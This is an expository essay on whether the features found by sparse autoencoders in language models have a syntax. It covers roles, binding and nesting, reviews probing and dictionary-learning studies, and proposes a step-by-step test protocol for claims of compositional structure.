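A network can also store order in the lengths of vectors instead of their directions. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary be (0, 1), and suppose the network stores the first item in a list at full length, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth. "John, Mary, John" is then stored as (1.01, 0.1), and the decimal places show where each name occurred. No direction stands for "second item", because all three positions use the same two directions.

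Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code of this kind. They trained recurrent networks of six sizes to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. They then tried to change one stored symbol by editing the network's vector in three ways. The first assumed that each position has its own set of directions, and the second assumed that each pair of neighbouring symbols does. The third removed the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, both scaled by a factor specific to that position.

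| Units in the network | Lists repeated correctly | Edit by position | Edit by neighbouring pair | Edit by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the edit by magnitude worked. The search for separate directions failed there, but it succeeded in small networks of a different design, so the method was probably not at fault. This suggests that some networks do record structure by magnitude. Language models may rarely do so, because they have thousands of dimensions and the larger networks in this experiment gave each position its own directions.

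A sparse dictionary could find the right directions for such a code and still lose the order. In the example, "John, John, Mary" is (1.1, 0.01). With a penalty weight α of 0.1, the autoencoder's usual shrinkage reduces this to (1.05, 0). Mary's coefficient is now zero, so she is missing from the list even though the dictionary has a perfectly accurate feature for her.

### A vector code for trees

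The single-level matrix binding described earlier can record order but not grouping. Wattenberg and Viégas extend it to trees in which every node has two children. If the children's vectors are c₁ and c₂, the node's vector is

r = M₁c₁ + M₂c₂

with the same two matrices at every level. Let a, b and c be the vectors for 8, 4 and 2. Applying the rule twice gives:

- (8 − 4) − 2: M₁(M₁a + M₂b) + M₂c = M₁M₁a + M₁M₂b + M₂c
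- 8 − (4 − 2): M₁a + M₂(M₁b + M₂c) = M₁a + M₂M₁b + M₂M₂c

The number 4 is the right child of a left child in the first tree and the left child of a right child in the second. The code keeps these places distinct only if M₁M₂ and M₂M₁ differ. If M₁ doubled every vector and M₂ tripled it, both products would turn b into 6b. Suppose instead that M₁ swaps a vector's two numbers and M₂ reverses the sign of the second. For b = (1, 0), M₁M₂b is (0, 1) and M₂M₁b is (0, −1). These matrices still fail for deeper trees, because swapping twice restores the original vector, so M₁M₁a is a. With random matrices in a space of many dimensions, all the products are almost certain to differ.

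The same procedure can take the tree apart at any level. If M₁ and M₂ are random rotations, undoing M₁ gives c₁ plus a term that looks like noise, and undoing M₁ again gives the left child of c₁. This would meet the liberal standard for nesting and solve the problem of the two clauses about John, Mary, Bill and Sally, because each clause would have its own branch. It would fail the strict standard, because "8 − 4" activates the directions M₁a and M₂b by itself but M₁M₁a and M₁M₂b inside the larger expression, and these are different dictionary entries.

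A fully branching tree of depth d holds 2ᵈ items, each in its own place. A dictionary needs a direction for every possible item at every place, so the number of directions doubles with each added level. Reading one place also becomes less reliable as the tree deepens. When the directions are random in a space of n dimensions, each of the other items in the tree adds an error with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the total error has a standard deviation of √((2ᵈ − 1)/n). The table applies this to 1,000 possible items and 4,096 dimensions. The correct item scores about 1, and the last column shows the typical score of the highest-scoring wrong item.

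| Depth | Items in the tree | Directions needed for all depths so far | Typical error | Best wrong item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 6,000 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 32 | 62,000 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 256 | 510,000 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,046,000 | 0.50 | 1.62 |

The code is still reliable at depth 5, makes frequent mistakes at depth 8, and usually returns a wrong item at depth 10. Real sentences branch much less than these trees. In a chain such as "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", each level adds only one or two items, so the error at depth 10 would stay well below 0.1. However, a deep chain could still lose items if the matrices do not preserve length. If each level kept 80 per cent of a vector's length, an item ten levels down would have a strength of only 0.11, and a sparsity penalty might remove it.

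Wattenberg and Viégas present this code as a possibility to look for in real networks. They note that transformers have a natural way to build something similar for small trees of fixed depth, because attention heads can read from grammatically connected words.

### Features that count depth

If models represent nesting, one might expect a dictionary to contain features for depth. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in small two-layer transformers. They trained one transformer on each of three artificial languages with known structure, and then trained autoencoders on the activations. The first language, Dyck-2, consists of correctly matched brackets of two types. The second consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator in front, and the third is a fragment of English with subjects, verbs and objects.

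The dictionaries contained many features with clear meanings. In the bracket language, one feature was active when at least 11 brackets were open, and its correlation with that description was 0.92. In the arithmetic language, another was active when the string needed exactly one more expression to be complete (0.97). In the English fragment, there were features for adverbs (over 0.99), adjectives (0.99), verbs (0.96) and conjunctions (0.93).

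However, a count of depth does not represent nesting. With the operator in front, (8 − 4) − 2 becomes "− − 8 4 2" and 8 − (4 − 2) becomes "− 8 − 4 2". Just before the final 2, both strings need exactly one more expression, so the counting feature would be active in both, although the numbers are grouped differently. A model can write valid strings in this language with a counter alone. A counter is not enough for two types of brackets, because "([" and "[(" both have depth 2 but the next closing bracket must be "]" in the first case and ")" in the second. Menon and colleagues found features whose value at an opening bracket determined their value at the matching closing bracket, usually at shallow depths. These features are closer to constituent structure because they connect the two ends of one unit.

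The features that Menon and colleagues tested by intervention had no visible effect. When they fixed the arithmetic counter at its highest value, at zero or at the negative of its highest value, the model still wrote the required number of expressions, whether one or eight, in every example they report. Changing the part-of-speech features had essentially no effect either. They then added a term to the training objective that rewarded features with predictable effects on the output. This produced working features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, though the model's sentences quickly became ungrammatical when the effects were large. In this grammar, what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, but what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb is the same everywhere. The new objective therefore produced working features only where the model could ignore sentence structure,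 and it produced none for brackets or arithmetic.

Another result suggests that the dictionaries lost information about nesting. The bracket model normally produced valid strings more than 99 per cent of the time. When it ran on the autoencoders' reconstructions, even the best type of set-up averaged only about 50 per cent, compared with over 99 per cent for arithmetic and 92 per cent for English. The dictionaries therefore did worst on the language in which tracking nesting matters most, though these models were very small.

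### Features for broken grammatical rules

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, examined dictionaries for six real language models, from GPT-2 to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They looked for features that detect grammatical errors, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, as in "these cats" and "these cat". The pairs cover 13 grammatical phenomena. For each one, they chose the features that were most active on the ungrammatical sentences compared with the grammatical ones, switched them off, and applied three criteria:

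1. The ungrammatical sentences become more probable, by more than when random features are switched off.
2. The probability of the grammatical sentences hardly changes.
3. The effect is greater on the ungrammatical sentences than on the grammatical ones.

Between 6 and 13 phenomena met the first criterion, depending on the model. Only one phenomenon met all three criteria in the same layer, and only in GPT-2. In GPT-2, for example, switching off the features for subject-verb agreement raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23, so the features evidently affected the probability of sentences in general.

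The formula for the third criterion is stricter than its description. It compares the probabilities of the two sentences after the features are switched off, so a phenomenon passes only if the model then favours the ungrammatical sentences on average. Determiner-noun agreement failed this criterion in GPT-2, although the effect on ungrammatical sentences (0.19) was about four times the effect on grammatical ones (0.05). It also failed the second criterion, so it would have failed overall even with a corrected formula.

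The result is good evidence against a general error detector in these dictionaries. We can infer little from it about whether they represent constituents, because a system with syntax doesn't need a separate detector for broken rules. A model can make "these cat" improbable just by assigning most of the probability after "these" to plural nouns such as "cats".

### Parse trees in the geometry of word vectors

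The most direct evidence for nesting comes from comparing the vectors of different words. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, a linear map fitted to make the squared distance between two words' mapped vectors match the number of links between the words in a dependency tree. Each link joins a word to one that depends on it. In "The cat chases the mouse", the verb has links to both nouns. If the map places "chases" at (0, 0), "cat" at (1, 0) and "mouse" at (0, 1), the squared distances match the link counts, which are 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns. But "The mouse chases the cat" has the same distances, so they cannot be used to determine who chases whom.

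Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, solved this with the original version of the polar probe, which added direction. In the example, subjects would lie along the first axis and objects along the second. The probe correctly identified the link, its type and its direction for 61 per cent of dependencies in Mistral 7B and 63 per cent in Llama 2 7B.

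They also tested nesting with 100 artificial sentences. "The book fascinates my teacher" became "The book that the boy reads fascinates my teacher", and a longer version added a phrase inside the inner clause. The words of the main clause kept nearly the same arrangement in the probe's space, and each type of link had a similar direction in inner and outer clauses. Fodor and Pylyshyn's mapping requires this consistency, since one relation recurs at different levels. However, the evidence comes mainly from plots, and the probe got some links in the complex sentences wrong.

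An exact code of this kind could not represent every nested sentence. Take "The dog that chased the cat bit the man that the girl knew." The path from "bit" to "cat" follows a subject link, a relative-clause link and an object link. The path from "bit" to "girl" follows the same types of link in reverse order. If each type of link always had the same direction, both paths would end at the same point, although six links separate the two words, because directions add up to the same total in any order. The doubling and tripling matrices have the same weakness. Diego-Simón and colleagues acknowledge this limit for family trees, where a mother's father is not a father's mother. Either the directions change with depth or something else in the vectors keeps such words apart.

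Later work found that the probes rely heavily on how close words are in the string. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, report that separating a subject from its verb by a few adverbs cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Adding a single phrase with another noun, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", produced more wrong parses than right ones. In ordinary text, the probes did no better on links at depth 10 than the model's raw activations. Yet in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest link was the easiest for the probes, because "fox" and "protects" are next to each other. This reliance on closeness may come partly from the probes' training data, in which most links join neighbouring words.

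A relation that depends on form should work whatever words it joins. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) found that probes do worse on relations whose head words are more varied, which suggests that the code is only partly abstract. However, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) found that in all 13 models tested, the distance between an embedded subject and its verb varies with the type of clause, even when the number of dependency links between them is the same. The vectors therefore contain some structure that a dependency tree leaves out.

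It is less clear that models use what these probes find. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models and found that accurate parse probes did not predict good performance on the same 13 grammatical phenomena. For difficult pairs of sentences, the probe had to find the crucial link and the model had to prefer the right sentence, and they succeeded or failed together only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. These correlations do not rule out that models use the structure, but they mean that a successful parse probe does not meet the causal condition.

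Since these relations lie in the differences between vectors, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training a dictionary on such differences, which might produce features for relations such as "subject of".

### Fixed depth and limited memory

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Building a tree's vector from the bottom up takes one step per level, because a node's vector depends on those of its children. If each layer can combine one level, a model with 32 layers can build at most 32 levels in a single pass. This limit does not necessarily mean that a transformer cannot have recursive representations.

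In the productivity argument, classicists blame people's failure to follow 33 clauses nested inside one another on limited memory, not on the lack of a rule. The same reasoning applies to a network if its rule would produce deeper structures given more resources. This is true of the tree code, since four times as many dimensions would halve the error without any change to the rule. It is not true of a dictionary with unrelated features for each depth, because every further level would need new primitives.

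Transformers are harder to classify because their layers have different weights. Combining parts at layer 10 may be a different operation from combining them at layer 20, and adding a layer means training new weights. But the nesting condition allows functionally equivalent relations and a limited number of levels, so fixed depth is only a weak objection to nesting, though it is a serious objection to unlimited productivity.

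A researcher could test for a single rule by fitting it on shallow sentences and applying it to deeper ones. They would first estimate the matrix that maps the features for names in a main clause to the features for the same names one clause down. If a single rule holds, applying the matrix twice should predict the features two clauses down for names not used in the estimate. Editing the model with the predicted features should then change its answers about the innermost clause.

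If the prediction fails, the pattern of errors would suggest why. If accuracy declines gradually as sentences contain more items, and improves in models with wider vectors, the model looks limited by memory. If accuracy collapses just beyond the nesting depths common in the training text, even in sentences with few items, the model has probably learned each depth separately.

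## What a syntax over features would have to contain

Roles, binding and nesting are separate pieces of a syntax, and a model could pass a test of one piece without having the rest. A researcher who claims that a model's features have a syntax should be able to supply six things:

1. A stock of atoms, which are features without meaningful parts.
2. A set of roles that an item can fill, such as agent or reason.
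3. A binding operation that joins fillers to roles and produces something that can itself fill a role.
4. A rule for reading the parts back out of the whole.
5. A rule that derives the meaning of the whole from its parts and their roles.
6. Evidence that the network responds to the arrangement of the parts.

Anyone can write down the first five without examining a network. Only the sixth ties the syntax to a particular model.

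### One sentence written out

"John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" needs only three roles, called relation, first and second here, if the same three apply at every level. In "John loves Mary", the relation is "loves", John is first and Mary is second. In the whole sentence, the relation is "because", the clause about John is first and the clause about Bill is second:

[because, [loves, John, Mary], [hates, Bill, Sally]]

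The tree code can turn this into a vector if it has a third matrix. Let R, A and B be the matrices for relation, first and second. The two clauses and the sentence are then

p = R·loves + A·John + B·Mary

q = R·hates + A·Bill + B·Sally

s = R·because + A·p + B·q

and substituting the clauses into the last line gives

s = R·because + AR·loves + AA·John + AB·Mary + BR·hates + BA·Bill + BB·Sally

Each atom now has an address made up of matrices. The table shows what each part of the specification contributes.

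| Part | In this sentence | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | The four names, the two verbs and "because" | Every sentence of this form needs its own feature, or 10¹⁶ features for 1,000 names and 100 verbs. |
| Roles | R, A and B | If A and B are the same, exchanging John and Mary leaves the vector unchanged, and so does exchanging the two clauses. |
| Binding with reusable output | A and B apply to whole clauses as well as to names. | The clauses can only be added together, and the sum fits eight different sentences. |
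| Reading back | Undoing A twice gives John, plus some noise. | Each sentence could have a unique vector, like a serial number, that reveals nothing about John. |
| Meaning | s is true if p and q are true and q is the reason for p. | Nothing settles whether the second clause is the reason or the result. |
| Evidence | After p and q change places, the model takes John's love to be the reason for Bill's hatred. | The structure may exist only in the researcher's notation. |

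A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors would not find this structure by itself. For 1,000 names and 100 verbs, it would list 4,201 directions, with each name in four places, each verb in two, and "because" in one. The syntax describes the same directions with 1,101 atoms and three matrices. It can therefore be added to the dictionary, rather than replace it, by giving each entry an atom and an address. The entry "John as the agent of the reason", for example, becomes the atom John at the address BA.

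### Multiplying features

A standard autoencoder can only add features together, so a concept that differs from the sum of its parts needs a feature of its own. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, changed the decoder so that it also multiplies features. For two active features with strengths z₁ and z₂, the reconstruction includes

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₁z₂e₁₂

where e₁₂ is a direction for the pair. The last term is zero unless both features are active. In their main example, "star" and "coffee" together produce a direction for Starbucks. PolySAE also has terms for triples. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, so PolySAE does not learn a separate direction for each one. It projects the code into a small space, typically of 64 dimensions, and multiplies the values there.

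Across four language models and three kinds of autoencoder, the new decoder reconstructed activations about as accurately as the standard one. On a scale of 0 to 100, classifiers that used a single feature scored about 8 points higher on average with the new decoder. The gain was 11.7 points in GPT-2 Small but only 3.3 in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model.

Koromilas and colleagues give three reasons to think that the products capture composition, and each has a weakness. The strength of a pair's interaction barely correlated with how often the two features occurred together (0.06), but random interactions would also have a correlation near zero. GPT-4o-mini rated 12 per cent of 70,000 pairs highly interpretable, which means little without the rate for randomly chosen pairs. The researchers also combined pairs of features to steer GPT-2 towards compound concepts, such as "Canada" and "oil" for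 the Keystone pipeline, and the target word became more likely relative to other words in 71 per cent of cases. But they added the features' ordinary directions, d₁ + d₂, so the test did not involve the interaction term.

The name "Starbucks" is also a poor example of constituent structure because, like the idiom "kicked the bucket", it does not get its meaning from the words inside it.

Multiplication does not solve the binding problem either. If "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" activate the same three features at strength 1, every product of those features is 1 for both sentences, so the reconstructions are identical. A more elaborate decoder would not help, because it receives only the code, which is the same for both sentences. Role-marked features would separate these two sentences, but a sentence with two clauses could activate two agents, two verbs and two patients, which form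 eight agent-verb-patient products. All eight would equal 1, although only two of them describe the sentence. The result of an interaction also cannot enter another interaction, because it is part of the reconstructed vector, not the code. PolySAE could therefore help supply atoms by removing the need for some compound features, but it has no roles and no reusable binding.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that networks store both the identity of concepts and the way they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy with "birthday" and anxiety with "diagnosis". Claflin trained an autoencoder for OpenLLaMA-3B jointly with a second component that adds further linear terms and products of features. The reconstruction error was 41 per cent lower than that of an ordinary autoencoder.

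Most of the benefit came from the linear terms. When the model ran on the reconstructions, its output probabilities were 50.9 per cent closer to normal with the linear terms alone and 51.9 per cent closer with the products as well. Claflin also changed the strength of one "integration feature", and the effect on the model's choice of words depended jointly on formality and emotion. But this was the most sensitive of 7,500 features, and the result was only modestly significant (p = 0.027). The strongest activations of such features were mainly on words like "that" and punctuation marks, so it is unclear what the features represent. Formality and emotion also describe the same text, so the model does not need to bind them to different things. The experiment is some evidence that features interact, but it does not show that they have roles, a way to read parts back or a rule of meaning.

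### Trees and graphs of concepts

Other designs build structure into the dictionary. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges features in a tree, where a child can be active only when its parent is. This rule alone can link unrelated concepts. In one dictionary, a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for those political words would have counted as its child. Cao and colleagues therefore added a training objective that pushes a parent's direction towards the concepts its children represent. Their method found more coherent parent-child pairs than earlier methods did.

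A tree that runs from "animal" to "dog" orders concepts by generality. Each link states a fact about a kind of thing, such as that dogs are animals, and this fact holds whether the dog chases the cat or the cat chases the dog. Constituent structure relates an expression to its parts, so it differs between "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" even though the words are the same.

Such a tree even satisfies the stipulation that a constituent is tokened whenever the whole is, because "animal" is active whenever "dog" is. The stipulation is necessary but not sufficient, because a constituent must also fill a role in the whole, and "animal" fills no role in "dog".

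Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, let a feature have no parent, one parent or several. Their method compares complete sets of parents, and it recovered every set in a toy model with known relations. This comes closer to constituent structure, because a "red triangle" feature could have "red" and "triangle" as its parents, and a reader could then look up the compound's parts. But the parents are unordered, so features for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would both have "John", "loves" and "Mary" as parents. Such graphs can help to separate atoms from compounds and to identify a compound's parts, but they do not show which role each part plays.

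### Relations between positions

A dictionary could describe pairs of positions instead of one vector at a time. Wattenberg and Viégas propose, but do not test, training a dictionary on the differences between token vectors. This would suit relations that models store as directions, such as "follows" in the polar probe's space.

Differences work less well for binding identifiers. Suppose again that Ann and Rome share the identifier (1, 0), while Oslo has (0, 1). Subtracting Rome's identifier from Ann's gives (0, 0), so the correct pair would activate no identifier feature. Subtracting Oslo's gives (1, −1), which would activate one even though Ann and Oslo do not belong together. The difference between two vectors would also retain the names and cities, so the dictionary would have to use many of its entries to represent them.

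Multiplying across positions works better, because matching identifiers have a high inner product. An attention head makes this kind of comparison when it scores an earlier position by the inner product of a "query" from the current position and a "key" from the earlier one. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows how to split this score into contributions from pairs of features:

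score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ sᵢⱼ + remaining terms

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current position, zⱼ is the strength of feature j at the other position, and sᵢⱼ is a fixed number that comes from the head's weights.

Suppose a question about where Bob lives activates the features "second pair" and "city wanted" at the last token. Rome has the features "first pair" and "city", and Oslo has "second pair" and "city". All strengths are 1. If the head's weights give 6 for two matching "second pair" features, 1 for "city wanted" combined with "city", and 0 for every other combination, Oslo scores 7 and Rome scores 1. After the usual normalisation, Oslo receives more than 99 per cent of the attention that the two cities share, because the "second pair" match contributes six of its seven points.

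This supplies the rule by which the model matches items at different positions, which a dictionary trained on single vectors lacks. The rule can also have a direction, because the number for feature i in the query and feature j in the key can differ from the number for j in the query and i in the key. PolySAE's products are the same in either order.

Researchers have begun to apply such breakdowns to real models. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the model's output. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space shared by queries and keys into small, interpretable parts. Attention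 scores are high when features of the query and key align within these parts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looks for rules that connect the features entering a head with those leaving it. The multitoken transcoder, described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, predicts a layer's output from its input and gives each feature its own pattern of attention across positions.

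Attention scores can supply part of the rule for reading items back, but they leave three gaps. They show which positions a head attends to, but not what it copies from them. The sum over feature pairs also omits any identifier left in the dictionary's reconstruction error, so a researcher should compare the sum with the head's actual score. And a match between Ann and Rome links their positions but doesn't produce a unit that can fill a role in a larger proposition.

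### Matching structure to behaviour

A description can have a neat structure that does not correspond to what the model does. *Compositional interpretability* is an attempt to rule this out mathematically. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) represents a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires. In this framework, the diagram is the model's syntax, and the functions that the boxes compute are its semantics. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) builds on the framework by requiring that the explanation of each box based on its place in the diagram agree with the explanation based on what it computes.

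For example, a researcher might label a box "finds the agent" because it connects verbs to nouns. If the box returns the first noun, it will return Mary for "Mary is loved by John", where the agent is John. The interpretation then fails because the label doesn't match the function. This formally answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's warning about labels, since a label counts only if the component's behaviour supports it.

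However, "syntax" in this framework means the structure of the computation, and the representations that pass through it may have no constituents. Tull and colleagues' examples include bag-of-words models, which add up word vectors. Such a model has a valid diagram, although its output is the same for any word order. The framework therefore sets a standard for the rule of meaning but does not supply the atoms, the roles or the binding operation. Tull and colleagues also note that the parts of a transformer usually have no interpretation in advance, and they leave open how a model could learn a meaningful structure.

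Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest explanation that is faithful enough to the model. By a rough count, this preference would favour a syntax over a flat dictionary only when sentences are nested deeply enough. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, one matrix takes up as much room as 4,096 directions, so three matrices and 1,101 atoms are equivalent to 13,389 directions. A flat dictionary needs only 4,201 directions for sentences like the one about John and Bill, and 8,403 if both clauses are themselves "because" sentences. With one more level it needs 16,807, which makes the syntax the shorter description. A model could have a syntax even though a flat list describes its behaviour on shallow sentences more briefly.

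### A transformer designed for symbols

A transformer can be built to process symbols. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes one designed to fill in templates. Its input includes an example in which "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)". The template is that "x was V by y" becomes "V (y, x)", so "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" should become "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The task also includes strings of random symbols, so that knowledge of English cannot help.

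Smolensky and colleagues first wrote the procedure as a production system, which is a list of condition-action rules. When certain variables have the values a rule's condition specifies, its action writes new values into variables. A compiler then translated these rules into instructions for queries, keys and values, and turned those instructions into the weights of a slightly modified transformer. Because they designed the network, they know what every neuron and connection contributes. They also proved that their programming language can express any computation a Turing machine can perform.

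In this network, x, V and y are roles that can hold phrases of different lengths, and the output depends on which phrase fills which role. The network therefore shows that a type of transformer can use roles and read their fillers back. Smolensky and colleagues list composition and recursion among the extensions still to be developed, so the design is a less complete example of nesting. They also say that they do not address how training gives language models such abilities. The design yields precise hypotheses about trained models, but it is not evidence about them.

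Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that anyone who gives features a syntax has conceded their argument, because the connectionists of 1988 were trying to explain thought without one. That is fair as a comment on that debate, and specifying a syntax does mean accepting their main point, that structure is necessary. Smolensky, one of their main opponents, now writes with his colleagues that finding mechanisms like their own in trained language models would vindicate symbolic theory. They add that the symbols would then have emerged through learning from data, which purely symbolic systems have not achieved. On either side's view, whether a trained network has the necessary structure remains an empirical question.

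### A test protocol

A suitable test uses sentences of the form "P because Q" with invented names. Four names and two verbs can form 48 such sentences, so a random guess at the whole structure is right about 2 per cent of the time. Before collecting the test data, the researcher should fix the model, layer, token positions, dictionary and all the rules of the proposed syntax.

| Step | Sign of failure | Controls |
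|---|---|---|
| 1. Apply the analysis to artificial vectors made with the tree code, and to plain sums of the same atoms. | It misses the structure in the first set or finds structure in the second. | Match the real activations in dimensions, number of items and noise. |
| 2. Ask the model who loves whom, who hates whom and why. | It answers some arrangements correctly and others at chance. | Include every arrangement equally often, so that guessing from word order does not help. |
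| 3. Replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and ask again. | Accuracy falls, especially for sentences with two clauses. | Add random errors of the same size to the original activations. |
| 4. Run the held-out combination test on the atoms. | A part's feature disappears in some combinations. | Use other dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and random seeds. |
| 5. Run the linear-map test on the roles. | The map fails on held-out names, or a constant shift does equally well. | Include passives and sentences such as "It is Mary that John loves." |
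| 6. Use the binding rule to predict the model's internal state for new arrangements of two clauses. | The prediction is no closer to the right arrangement than to the others. | Include clauses that share a verb, and put the reason first in half of the sentences. |
| 7. Fit the binding rule to single clauses, then apply it to clauses inside "because" sentences. | Each level needs a new rule. | Compare with sentences of equal length in which "and" joins the clauses. |
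| 8. Exchange the roles of two items or clauses inside the model, without adding or removing any. | The answers stay the same, or change in a way that the rule of meaning does not predict. | Make random changes of the same size, and exchange the items twice, which should restore the original answers. |

The researcher should repeat steps 4 to 7 on the same model with random weights, to see how much structure comes from the input and the analysis alone. They should also repeat these steps after shuffling the labels that match items to roles. If the scores stay high after shuffling, the method can fit a structure that is not there.

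The implications of a failure depend on the step. Failure at step 1 shows that the method is unreliable, so its results on a real model could not be trusted. Failure at step 2 leaves no successful behaviour for a syntax to explain. If the model passes step 2 but fails step 3 or 4, the dictionary may be at fault, and the remaining tests should use the activation vectors directly. Failure at steps 5 to 7 is evidence against the syntax being tested. The researcher can revise that syntax but must then test the revision on new sentences.

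Step 8 needs the most care, because a model may hold the same information in several places. If an exchange at the full stop has no effect, the model may still be using the names and their binding identifiers at earlier positions. The researcher should then repeat the exchange at each of those positions, and at all of them together, before concluding that the model does not use the structure.
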